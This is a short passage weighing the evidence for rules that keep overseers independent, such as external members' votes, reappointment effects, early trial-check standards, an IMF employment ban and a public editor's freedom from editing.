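Researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these rules. Statistical evidence suggests that external members' votes contain information, and weaker evidence suggests that the prospect of reappointment changes how they vote. The case for stricter standards in early checks of a trial is mathematical. The ban on later IMF employment and the public editor's freedom from editing are supported mainly by common sense and years of use. Both may well work, since they remove obvious reasons to please management. But long use is weak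 evidence that they do, because an institution may also keep a critic whose criticism rarely forces it to change.
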